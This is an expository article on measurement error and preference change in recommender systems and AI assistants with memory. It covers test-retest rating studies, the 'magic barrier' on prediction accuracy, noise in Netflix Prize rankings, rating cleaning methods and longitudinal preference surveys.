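# Preference Change and Measurement Error in Personalised Systems

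## What a personalised system measures when it estimates a preference

A personalised system adapts what it offers to an estimate of what each user likes. The best-known kind is the recommender, the software that picks the next film on a streaming service or the next clip in a video feed. A newer kind is the AI assistant with memory, a chatbot that stores notes from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. Neither can observe a user's preferences directly. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on the short-video service YouTube Shorts, calls the difference between the behaviour a recommender records and the preference it is meant to measure the "measurement gap".

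A preference is a person's ranking of options at a given time and in a given context. A person may rank a comedy above a documentary on Friday night and below it on Sunday afternoon, without contradiction. A stated preference is what the person says they like or want, in a rating, a survey answer or an instruction. An inferred preference is a system's estimate of what the person prefers, based on behaviour such as clicks or viewing time.

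### One evening, one request

A hypothetical viewer, Nadia, opens her film service and sees a grid of posters, each with a predicted star rating. She clicks on a thriller, stops it after 12 minutes, then plays a 95-minute comedy to the end and gives it four stars out of five. The service now has several signals, which are recorded answers or actions from which it estimates a preference. The four stars are a stated preference. The click shows that the poster and title attracted her before she had seen any of the film. The viewing times are harder to interpret. She may have stopped the thriller because she disliked it, because the phone rang, or because she remembered having seen it. The 95 minutes recorded for the comedy include half an hour when she was cooking.

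Viewing time is also a flawed measure of preference because it depends on the length of the video. Thirty seconds is all of a thirty-second clip but a sixth of a three-minute one, so a system that rewards seconds watched favours long videos. Chang and colleagues point out that rewarding the share watched favours short ones. They also describe three people who have identical viewing times because each watches a long video to the end, though one scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike".

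Nadia asks an assistant to suggest a non-violent film for an evening with her parents, and its software saves the note "prefers non-violent films". Later, she asks for a film to watch alone. The software adds the note to the language model's input, and the model suggests gentle films. The note left out that her first request was for one evening and that she would be watching with her parents. What she said was true, and her tastes have not changed since.

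### The measurement equation

A simple equation separates the things that went into each of these signals:

signal = preference at that time and in that context + systematic error + random error

Random error is variation with no consistent direction, so it averages out over many observations. Systematic error pushes in a consistent direction, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. (The equation needs numbers, so it treats a preference as a position on a scale such as one to five stars. For viewing time, where a longer film may multiply the signal and not just add to it, the equation is only a rough guide.)

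Suppose that on Friday Nadia's liking for the comedy is 3.6 stars. The service displays a prediction of 4.5, which raises her answer by 0.3, and slips and rounding scatter her answers by about 0.5 in either direction. The service can learn little from a single rating. If she could rate the film afresh a hundred times under the same conditions, the scatter in the average would shrink by a factor of ten, the square root of a hundred, from 0.5 to 0.05. The average would settle at 3.9, still 0.3 above her liking. Another hundred thousand ratings would reduce the scatter further but would not remove that 0.3 error.

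The figures are invented, but experiments have found both effects. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of ratings on the film site MovieLens, cites earlier experiments in which the same user rated the same item differently on different occasions, and others in which showing users a predicted rating moved their own ratings towards it. It also notes a bias that can't be detected from any single rating. People rate what they chose to watch, and they choose what they expect to like, so their ratings are a poor guide to how they would rate the films they passed over.

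Whether an error counts as random depends on what the system averages over. Tiredness lowers some of Nadia's ratings, but the effect would average out over a year of mixed evenings. If she only watches films late on Fridays, when she is tired, it lowers all her ratings, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

Suppose Nadia gave a heist film four stars in March and three in September. Her preference may have changed because she no longer likes heist films as much. She may have watched it in a bad mood in September and did like it less that evening, though a service that wants to estimate her usual liking would treat the mood's effect as error. The service may have asked in March how much she enjoyed the film and in September whether she would recommend it, and she could answer those questions differently. Or she may have tapped the wrong rating by mistake. The two ratings are equally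 consistent with all of these explanations. Distinguishing unreliable answers from changing tastes requires more than two ratings, as well as some assumptions about the errors.

An error can also arise before anyone rates anything. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) uses a framework from the political scientists Adcock and Collier that divides measurement into four stages: a loose background concept, an explicit definition, an instrument and the resulting measurements. "What Nadia likes" is a background concept. If the company defines it as hours watched, it will measure the wrong thing even if it records those hours perfectly.

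### How ratings and choices become estimates

Most recommenders use some form of collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's ratings from those of other people. *GroupLens* (1994), an early system for sorting through online discussion articles, used the rule of thumb that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. The simplest version finds users whose past ratings resemble Nadia's and averages their ratings of a film she has not seen, giving closer matches more weight. If a user with weight 0.9 gave the film five stars and a user with weight 0.6 gave it three, the prediction is (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 3) / 1.5, or 4.2 stars. A common later version, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every film a short list of numbers. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts* (Zafari, Moser and Baarslag, 2018) describes the basic form, which multiplies each of Nadia's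 numbers by the film's corresponding number and adds the products to predict her rating. Training adjusts all the lists to make the squared gap between predicted and observed ratings small, with a penalty on large numbers to keep the model from fitting every chance variation in the data.

Where people compare two options and pick one, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a score, s, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the scores:

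P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Developers of language models fit this model to preference labels, which people produce by comparing two of a language model's responses to the same prompt and marking the better one.

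The formula allows for random error, since the lower-scoring option sometimes wins, but it has no separate term for systematic error. If people tend to pick the response on the left, and one kind of response appears there more often, that kind's score rises. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the preference labels used for training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which would be a score lead of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. But probabilistic models of choice do not distinguish this person from one who has no preference, or from one who responds to surface wording and the order of presentation.

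Both methods, in their usual form, also treat the preference as fixed. Nadia's list of numbers is undated, so a rating from five years ago counts as much as last night's, and the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula don't depend on time or setting. Zafari and colleagues wrote in 2018 that very few recommendation models had accounted for drift in preferences. The exceptions they describe let parts of the model vary with time and separate two kinds of change that look alike in the data: a viewer whose taste moves from action films to drama, and a strict viewer who used to give the best film three stars and now gives it five.

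### Settled tastes and constructed preferences

The equation assumes that there is a preference for the signal to measure. Economists and psychologists have disagreed about that for half a century.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are stable over time and the same for everyone. Economists should therefore explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes or skills. Their example is a listener who hears good music and then wants more of it. In their model, the listener produces "music appreciation" from time and accumulated skill. Listening builds that skill, so each hour of music yields more appreciation and the effective cost of appreciation falls. The listener then consumes more of it with no change in taste. A viewer who watches more and more subtitled films might likewise have become better at following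 them.

Stigler and Becker treated tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They presented this as a useful assumption and conceded that it could not be proved directly. Recommender systems rely only on the stability part, since personalisation is pointless if everyone has the same tastes. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment built on their framework, found considerable differences between people at a single point in time, which supports dropping the similarity part.

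The rival view is that people often build a preference while they answer, from whatever the question and setting draw their attention to. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the research on it, much of which concerns preference reversal, where a person prefers A when asked one way and B when asked another, although both questions should give the same ranking.

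The classic demonstration, Lichtenstein and Slovic's (1971) *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male students pairs of bets with equal or similar average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had done so. By contrast, 144 never put a higher price on the safer bet after choosing the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting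 downwards too little, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing between two bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used a small model to test whether unreliability alone could produce this pattern. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, the same in both tasks, and let the student misreport that preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The observed proportions then determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. In three experiments, one of them played for real money, the data gave values between 0.270 and 0.315, so no error rates could make the model fit. The imbalance between the two kinds of reversal is further evidence against unreliability alone. In the first experiment, 42.5% of responses combined choosing the safer bet with pricing the long shot higher, and 3.1% combined choosing the long shot with pricing the safer bet higher.

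One student's answers show both kinds of error. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, he had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600. He priced the safe bet at 400 each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Averaging removes the kind of scatter seen in the long-shot prices. But their average is 567, and there is no reason to expect that more prices would have brought it below 400, his price for the bet he chose.

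According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals with experiments designed around thirteen possible objections, including the suspicion that people behave oddly in front of psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that few people face when they rate films.

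A more recent experiment limits what the reversals can prove. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) inferred what each bet was worth to a participant from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. Most reversals vanished under this measure, but they were as strong as ever when the same people stated a value directly. People's choices were mostly consistent with one another, and so were their valuations, so the reversals came from comparing the two rather than from random answers.

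This matters for the equation because error has to be measured from a reference. If tastes are settled, that reference exists before the question is asked. If people construct their preferences, a system's designer has to decide which question counts as the reference and cannot settle this from the data. Slovic cautions that calling the long shot "overpriced" does not make the choice the true preference. He also limits the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Probably only some films fit that description. Nadia's opinion of a favourite she has seen six times is likely to stay the same when the question is reworded, but her opinion of an unknown director's first film may change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that eliciting a preference also helps to form it, which complicates measurement in conversation.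 For example, an assistant that asks Nadia whether she wants "something light or something challenging" has supplied the terms in which she will answer.

A system that acts on its estimates offers whatever scores highest, so an error matters when it changes the order. Adding 0.3 stars to every film leaves Nadia's list as it was, but adding 0.3 only to long films, or to films that people click on impulse and later regret, changes it. The effect of an error can also depend on the shape of the noise. In the economic model of *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025), whether measurement error increases market concentration depends on how symmetric the noise is.

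## Asking people to rate the same films again

Nadia's two ratings of the heist film could not show whether her taste had changed, but pairs of ratings from many people and films can at least indicate how much repeat ratings tend to differ. Researchers have collected such pairs since the 1990s to measure test-retest agreement, which is how often, or how closely, people's answers match when they answer the same question again.

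### How closely second ratings match the first

In 1993, the American telecommunications research company Bellcore began a trial of a film recommender that worked by email. Each user received an alphabetical list of 500 titles and gave each one they had seen a score from 1 to 10. Hill, Stead and colleagues asked 100 early users to score the same list again six weeks later (*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, 1995). Only 22 did, and three of them sent back scores that matched their first ones perfectly. Hill and colleagues took these for copies and left them out. For the other 19, the correlation between first and second scores was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

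A correlation of 0.83 is high, but 19 volunteers who were willing to go through 500 titles twice were probably more careful than most users. Anyone who looked up half of their old answers would also have raised the correlation without producing a perfect copy. And a correlation doesn't measure shifts that affect all films equally. If everyone had scored every film a point lower the second time, it would still have been 0.83.

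In 2009, Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver published a larger experiment that reported the disagreement in stars. They asked 118 people to rate films in three separate trials. The films came from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict Netflix customers' ratings. The researchers measured disagreement by the root-mean-square difference, which is the square root of the average squared gap between a person's two ratings of each film. Someone who changes half of their ratings by one star and repeats the rest has a root-mean-square difference of 0.71. The values in the experiment ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156.

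*Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on inconsistent ratings and summarises what affected whether people gave a film the same rating again. They were more consistent at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Grouping films that were likely to get similar ratings also seemed to improve consistency. People were more consistent, too, when they rated films in quick succession, which Al Jurdi and colleagues find counter-intuitive. Perhaps people hesitate over films they have no clear opinion about, in which case making them hurry would not make their ratings more consistent.

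The third experiment took place in April and May 2011 on Moviepilot, a commercial film site with more than a million users. *Users and Noise* (Said, Jain and colleagues, 2012) used it to estimate the highest accuracy a recommender could reach, and *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) describes it in detail. The survey showed users random films they had already rated and asked for a new rating on the site's scale of 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The 306 people who gave at least 20 new ratings gave 6,299 in total, covering 2,329 films. The earlier ratings came from users' normal use of the site, so the time between the two ratings varied from film to film.

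In the Bellcore and Moviepilot studies, people judged films from memory and didn't have to rewatch them before answering again. Some of the disagreement between their answers may therefore come from fading memories. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, avoided this by using trailers. Their 67 participants, from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, watched trailers for popular films and television shows and rated five of them five times each, giving 1,675 ratings. They also watched other trailers in between, which were meant to make their earlier answers harder to remember.

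In 35% of cases the rating never changed, in about 50% it moved between two values, and in 15% it took three or more. These seem to be percentages of person-trailer combinations, although Jasberg and Sizov describe them as percentages of users. The 67 people and five trailers make 335 combinations, and they count 213 in which the rating varied, which leaves 36% in which it did not. The share of people who never changed any rating could therefore be much lower than 35%, since someone who rates one trailer consistently may not do so for another. Depending on the trailer, between 50% and 90% of participants did not give the same rating all five times.

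### Separating changed tastes from random error

Suppose that a group of people rate the same films in two sessions some months apart, and that the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.60. This number depends on two things. Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real differences and not random error. Stability is how closely people's true preferences in one session correlate with their true preferences in a later one. If the ratings are equally reliable in both sessions, then:

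correlation between the ratings = reliability × stability

The observed correlation of 0.60 could come from perfectly stable tastes and a reliability of 0.60, from perfectly reliable ratings and a stability of 0.60, or from a reliability of 0.75 and a stability of 0.80. No amount of data from two sessions can separate reliability from stability, because there is one equation and two unknowns. Hill's 0.83 is ambiguous in the same way.

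A third session can settle it, because random error and changing tastes affect the correlations differently. Random error lowers all of them by the same factor, however far apart the sessions are. Changes in taste accumulate, so they lower the correlation between the first and third sessions more than the correlation between neighbouring ones. The sociologist David Heise worked out how to use this in 1969. Let r12 be the correlation between the ratings in sessions one and two, and so on:

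r12 = reliability × stability from session 1 to 2

r23 = reliability × stability from session 2 to 3

r13 = reliability × stability from session 1 to 2 × stability from session 2 to 3

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

Dividing r13 by this reliability gives the stability over the whole period:

stability from session 1 to 3 = r13² / (r12 × r23)

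If r12 and r23 are both 0.60 and r13 is 0.50, reliability is 0.36 / 0.50, or 0.72, and stability is 0.25 / 0.36, or 0.69. In this invented group, 28% of the variation in any one session is random error, and tastes have also changed noticeably. The table shows how much both estimates depend on r13, the correlation between the first and last sessions.

| Invented case | r12 | r23 | r13 | Reliability | Stability, session 1 to 3 |
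|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing tastes only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Both, with remembered answers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The method rests on three assumptions: ratings are equally reliable in every session, the random errors in different sessions are unrelated, and tastes in the first session influence tastes in the third only through tastes in the second. Remembering an earlier answer breaks the second assumption. Suppose people in the second row of the table recall some of their ratings from one session to the next, but not across two. The correlations between neighbouring sessions rise to 0.70 while r13 stays at 0.50, and the calculation gives the values in the last row. The ratings look almost free of error and the tastes look unstable, though the true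 reliability and stability are the same as in the second row. Longer intervals between sessions weaken memory, but they also give tastes more time to change.

Seasonal tastes break the third assumption. Someone who loves Christmas films every December but avoids them in June has more similar tastes in sessions one and three than in neighbouring sessions. If the correlations are 0.50 between neighbouring sessions and 0.60 between sessions one and three, the formula gives a stability of 1.44, which is impossible. A researcher would notice that result, but small errors in the correlations are harder to spot and can still change the estimates a good deal. If r13 in the main example were 0.45 instead of 0.50, reliability would be 0.80 and stability 0.56. An experiment with 19 people could easily be out by that much.

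The formula also cannot detect systematic error. If Nadia rates every film by a famous director half a star too high every time she is asked, the formula includes the extra half star in its estimate of her true preference.

### The lowest error a predictor can reach

If people do not repeat their own ratings, no system can predict them perfectly. Hill and colleagues had already used their correlation of 0.83 to estimate the limit. That correlation was between two sets of noisy ratings. A perfect prediction of people's liking would contain no noise, so its correlation with one set of ratings could be as high as the square root of 0.83, or 0.91. Their own system reached 0.62, and the ratings of two well-known film critics reached 0.22. The calculation treats all disagreement over the six weeks as random error. If some of it came from changing tastes, the ratings were more reliable than 0.83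 and the true limit was higher than 0.91.

According to Al Jurdi and colleagues, the computer scientist Jonathan Herlocker and his co-authors noticed that film recommenders all seemed to reach an average error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale once researchers had tuned them as well as they could. They suspected that natural variability in people's ratings was preventing further progress, and in 2004 they named this limit the "magic barrier".

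Said and Bellogín derive it as follows. Call the average rating that Nadia would give a film, over many independent attempts, μ. Any single rating is μ + ε, where ε is a random error that averages zero. If a system predicts a rating of f, its average squared error is:

average of (μ + ε − f)² = (μ − f)² + variance of ε

Expanding the square also produces a term with ε multiplied by (μ − f), but that term averages zero because ε does. The system can affect only the first part of what remains. The best it can do is predict f = μ, which leaves the variance of Nadia's own answers. Averaging over all people and films, and taking the square root to get back to stars, gives:

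magic barrier = √(mean variance of people's repeated ratings)

Suppose that the standard deviation of Nadia's ratings of a film is 0.5 stars, and that for two friends it is 0.8 and 1.0. The variances are 0.25, 0.64 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.63, and the barrier is the square root of that, about 0.79 stars. The least consistent friend accounts for more than half of the total variance.

A system can do better than the barrier on one set of ratings, by luck or because it has fitted the random errors in those ratings. Said and Bellogín therefore regard any improvement beyond the barrier as probably meaningless. The derivation also assumes that the system's only inputs are the user and the film. A system that also had data on the date, or on how tired Nadia was, could predict some of what otherwise looks like random error. And because the barrier is a limit on accuracy in predicting ratings, a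 system can reach it and still reproduce any systematic error in them, such as a shift towards a prediction the user was shown.

Researchers have to estimate the variances from a few ratings per film. For each person and film, Said and Bellogín average the ratings, square each rating's distance from that average, and divide the sum of the squares by the number of ratings. This underestimates the variance, because the average of a few ratings always lies closer to them than the true μ does. The usual correction is to divide by one less than the number of ratings, which doubles the variance when there are only two ratings, as on Moviepilot. Al Jurdi and colleagues give the Moviepilot barrier as 0.61 points on the ten-point scale. If that figure comes from the formula as written, the corrected barrier is about 0.86. Moviepilot's own recommender had an error of about 1.8, so it had plenty of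 room to improve under either figure.

The estimates for five-star scales are fairly close once they are in the same units. The difference between two ratings contains the random error of both, so dividing Amatriain's figures by √2 gives a barrier of 0.39 to 0.58 stars, if tastes did not change between trials. Jasberg and Sizov report 0.733 stars, but only for the 213 combinations of person and trailer in which the rating varied. Including the 122 in which it did not vary would lower the figure to about 0.58.

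Jasberg and Sizov also estimated a barrier for the Netflix Prize. They assumed that the variances from their trailer experiment applied to Netflix as well, because Netflix had not asked its customers to rate anything twice. They got 0.6687 stars, compared with the winning system's error of 0.8567, and concluded that an improvement of about 20% was still possible. The assumption is bold, because people may be more certain about a film they chose and watched than about a trailer someone showed them. Squared errors add, so these figures imply that the winner's predictions were typically about 0.54 stars away from the average rating a customer would have given. Some of that distance may reflect tastes that nobody could have worked out from the ratings Netflix held, so the gap does not show that any system could have closed it.

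### When the better system loses

Random error in ratings also affects comparisons between recommenders. Suppose one system predicts every μ exactly, while a rival's predictions are always 0.1 stars too high or too low. A researcher tests both on 100 ratings whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. On average, the perfect system's mean squared error will be lower by 0.1², or 0.01. But the random errors give that difference a standard deviation of 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 / √100, or 0.016, so the rival will have the lower error in about 27% of such tests. If the same people rated the same films again, the ranking could reverse even though neither system had changed.

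This happens because both systems are close to the barrier, where even a perfect system can have only a small lead. A rival that was off by 0.5 stars would win about one test in a thousand. Increasing the number of ratings to 10,000 reduces the typical shift to 0.0016, and the perfect system then almost never loses to the rival that is off by 0.1 stars.

In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) demonstrated such swaps with the five rounds of their trailer experiment. They scored three simple predictors on each round. One always predicted the person's average rating of the trailer, another predicted the person's first rating of it, and the third predicted three stars for everything. Their ranking changed from round to round, and the predictor that used first ratings could come out best or worst. The design guaranteed part of this result, though, because a predictor that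 repeats people's first-round answers cannot make any errors in the first round.

Jasberg and Sizov then turned to the Netflix Prize, which ranked entrants by root-mean-square error to four decimal places. The test set contained 2.8 million ratings. They estimated that inconsistency in people's answers would make an entrant's score vary by about 0.0006 if the same customers rated the same films again. From this they calculated a 24% chance that the third- and fourth-placed systems would swap places, and chances of between 41% and 50% for any two systems in places nine to twelve. They concluded that getting into the top ten might have been a matter of luck.

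These probabilities are probably too high, because the formula behind them treats the entrants' scores as independent, when all the systems were scored on the same ratings. If a customer carelessly taps one star for a film she loved, every system that predicted a high rating does worse, and most of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If two systems' predictions typically differ by 0.1 stars and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.67, in line with the Netflix estimate, the gap between their scores would typically change by about 0.00005 if customers rated the films again. The formula that assumes independence gives 0.00085. With the smaller figure, a lead of 0.0002 would be safe.

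The 0.1 is invented, and systems with similar scores can disagree by more than that. The calculation also leaves out the variation that a different sample of customers or films would add. Some places in the top ten may well have been luck, but Jasberg and Sizov's method cannot show how many. Even on their figures, the third-placed system had only a 4% chance of overtaking the leaders. Luck matters more in small evaluations, where a few hundred people judge two systems that are nearly as good as each other.

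### Removing noise from ratings

The direct remedy is to ask again and average the answers. Averaging two ratings with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the random error from, say, 0.8 to 0.57. *Rate It Again*, which Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues presented at the 2009 ACM conference on recommender systems (RecSys), used second ratings to clean up the data from which a recommender learns, and reported very significant gains in accuracy. Asking people to re-rate everything is impractical, so the paper also tested asking for second ratings of only some films, chosen according to the data or the user. It then compared the value of a second rating with that of a rating for a film the user had not rated before. This comparison matters because a film service can ask its users only a limited number of questions, and must choose between measuring a known opinion more precisely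 and learning about a part of the user's taste it has not seen.

Cleaning ratings can make a system look more accurate without improving its predictions. Suppose that the predictions are typically 0.5 stars away from people's average ratings and that single ratings have a random error of 0.8 stars. The measured error is √(0.25 + 0.64), or 0.94. If the researcher tests the same predictions against the average of two ratings, the measured error falls to √(0.25 + 0.32), or 0.75. This is 20% lower, but Nadia would see the same recommendations. Cleaning helps her only if it improves the predictions, so a fair comparison uses the same test ratings before and after cleaning.

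Most later methods try to find the errors without asking anyone to rate films again. Al Jurdi and colleagues trace these methods to a 2006 paper by Michael O'Mahony and co-authors, which compares each rating with a recommender's prediction and discards the rating if the gap is too large a fraction of the scale. If the recommender predicts that Nadia will give a film four stars and she gives it one, the gap is three-quarters of a one-to-five scale. Raciel Yera Toledo and co-authors developed a gentler version that sorts users and films by whether their ratings are mostly low, middling or high, flags the ratings that do not fit, and replaces some of them with predictions. Both methods reduced the measured error.

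These methods have trouble telling a mistake from an unusual taste. Nadia may have tapped one star by accident, or she may hate a film that people like her usually love. If she does hate it, her rating is among the most useful information the service has about her, and deleting it makes her look more like everyone else. Deleting ratings this way also tends to make the remaining ones easier to predict, because the deleted ratings are those the recommender got wrong. As a check, Al Jurdi and colleagues compare noise removal with removing ratings at random, which any worthwhile method should beat.

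Said and Bellogín looked for inconsistent users rather than inconsistent ratings. They call users coherent if they give similar ratings to films of the same genre. Their measure is the negative of the sum of the standard deviations of a user's ratings within each genre. In their example, one user rates three action films 4, 4 and 3, two comedies 1 and 2, and two horror films 3 and 3, which gives a coherence of −1.28. Another user rates the same action films 5, 4 and 3, the comedies 1 and 5, and the horror films 2 and 5, which gives −5.95.

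The measure needs no second ratings, but Said and Bellogín checked it against the Moviepilot survey, which had them. The best version had a rank correlation of −0.43 with users' individual barriers, so more coherent users tended to repeat their ratings more consistently. The number of ratings a user had given had a correlation of only −0.07. The relationship with coherence is still loose. The second user in the example may just be choosy about comedies and might give exactly the same ratings next year.

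Said and Bellogín then divided Moviepilot's users into "easy" and "difficult" ones by coherence. When they sorted by genre and tested only on the most coherent tenth, the recommender's error was 11.8 on a hundred-point scale. The only figure they give for all users is 28.6. Much of this difference would appear even if everyone's ratings were perfectly repeatable, because a user who gives every film 70 is perfectly coherent and any system can predict their next rating. According to Al Jurdi and colleagues, training only on easy users improved accuracy by 10% to 40%, while the difficult users generally got worse recommendations. The method may save computing time, but it doesn't help the people whose preferences are hardest to measure.

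More broadly, Al Jurdi and colleagues object that researchers nearly always judge noise removal by whether it makes predictions of stored ratings more accurate, when better accuracy need not mean better recommendations. They point out that Netflix did not use the algorithm that won its contest, and they attribute this to Netflix realising that a lower root-mean-square error did not guarantee better personalisation. Amatriain, who had moved to Netflix by 2012, took a similar view. In the preface to a workshop on evaluating recommenders that year, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote that users receive lists of items, not predicted ratings, so an evaluation should look at which items the system selects. Correcting a film's predicted rating from 1.5 stars to 2.0 may improve a system's accuracy, but the film will not appear on Nadia's list either way.

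Rating noise still matters where it changes the order of the list, which it can do even if the average error hardly changes. The objection is to using average error to judge whether cleaning ratings helps people. To show that it does, researchers would have to give users recommendations made with and without cleaning and see which they prefer, or which they are still glad of afterwards.

Another approach is to change how people rate. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a randomised trial on the recommendation platform Piki, where users had to wait briefly, for a time that varied between users, before they could choose "dislike", "like" or "super-like". The timers made people pickier and made different users' rating habits more alike, and there was some evidence that they improved the system. Ratings still depended more on who was rating than on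 the quality of the item, but quality counted for more than before. The trial did not ask anyone to rate an item again, so it cannot show whether waiting made individual users more consistent. The greater similarity between users helped the platform if it came from fewer people pressing "super-like" out of habit, but if some of the lost differences were real differences in taste, the platform lost information that personalisation depends on.

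### From films to other choices

Film ratings are convenient to study because a film stays the same between ratings and millions of people are willing to rate films. Few other preferences are as easy to measure twice. A family can say whether it likes its house a year after buying it, but by then it has lived there and can't answer the original question again. News recommendations go out of date within days. Even where a second rating is possible, the size of the error depends on the scale, the question and the people who agree to answer, so a barrier of 0.6 stars for films is little help in estimating the error for restaurants or jobs.

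*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), from the music-streaming service Deezer, points out that people repeat songs far more than films or books. Each time a song comes up, the listener either plays it or skips it, usually within the first 30 seconds, so the service gets something like a re-rating without asking for one. But a listener who skips a favourite song on its fifth play of the day may still love it. Having just heard a song can change how much someone wants to hear it now, whereas re-rating a film doesn't involve watching it again.

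Rating is also a different task from choosing. Nadia rates films one at a time, after she has seen them, with nothing at stake. On a Friday night she has to choose between films she has not seen, and a bad choice wastes her evening. The experiments with bets showed that answers can be consistent within each task and still conflict between tasks. Similarly, Nadia could give a harrowing war film five stars every time she was asked, with no random error, and never want to watch it after work.

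## Following people's stated preferences over months and years

Much of what an assistant might store about Nadia is more general than her opinion of a film, such as whether she likes spicy food, avoids crowds or works best in the morning. Researchers can ask people about such preferences at regular intervals and see how the answers change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) did this with 160 people in *HORIZONBENCH*, to help build a test of whether language models detect changes in a user's tastes.

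Participants completed seven surveys over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, from "strongly dislike" or "not at all important" to "strongly like" or "very important". Some items were concrete, such as the spiciness of food or the size of a crowd. Others concerned values, such as seeking recognition or helping others at personal cost. Participants also described a new experience they expected to have in the next two weeks, chose six preferences relevant to it, and rated those too. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

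### Ratings before and after a planned event

Li and colleagues wanted to know how often an event changes several preferences at once. They counted an event if two to five of its six ratings moved up or down by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had finished or were under way and had a full set of ratings, 17.5% met this criterion, with a 95% interval from 13.2% to 21.9%.

This measures how much the ratings moved, and random error moves ratings too. Suppose that nobody's preferences changed, and that error alone moved each rating by three points or more 13% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none of the six ratings moves that far is 0.87⁶, or 43%. The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 0.13 × 0.87⁵, or 39%. That leaves 18% of events with two or more large moves, and all six ratings almost never move that far together. Random error could therefore produce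 the whole 17.5%. The interval doesn't account for this, because it only allows for chance differences in who took part, and another 160 people would make random errors too.

It is harder to say whether 13% is realistic. For that figure, the errors in a single rating would need a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, if they follow a bell curve. The film experiments suggested errors of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 stars on a five-star scale, equivalent to 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Even at 0.9 points, only about 3% of events would meet the criterion by chance. But the film figures are a weak guide, because "seeking recognition" is probably harder to rate than a film.

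The number of ratings that changed is another clue. The table compares the published results with what independent errors would produce if they occurred often enough to match the share of events.

| Smallest move counted | Events meeting the criterion | Average ratings moved in those events | Chance per rating that would give the same share | Average ratings moved with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
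| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 25% | 2.44 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 13% | 2.20 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 7% | 2.11 |

Large moves cluster in the same events more than independent errors would. Some events may really change several related tastes, as when a new job affects someone's liking for early mornings, crowds and planning ahead. But the same clustering would also appear if some people answered less carefully than others. Suppose that no preferences change, but error moves a rating by three points 35% of the time for one participant in five and 6% of the time for everyone else. About 17% of events would then meet the criterion, with an average of 2.6 large moves each, which nearly matches the real figures.

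A baseline from planned events that did not take place, or from the 52 recurring preferences, would help to decide between these explanations. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of the 17.5%, and their paper reports neither baseline. If 12% of cancelled events had met the criterion, for example, the events taking place would explain only about 5.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. Both comparisons would be imperfect, because someone may grow keener on hiking while preparing for a trip that falls through, and the six preferences that people picked for an event may be less settled than the other 52.

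Later surveys provide a different check, because participants kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events. A lasting change in taste should still be visible two weeks later. If a three-point jump came from random error alone, the next rating should on average fall halfway back, because errors in the first and second ratings each account for half of the jump on average. A temporary change would also fade, so this check can only identify lasting changes.

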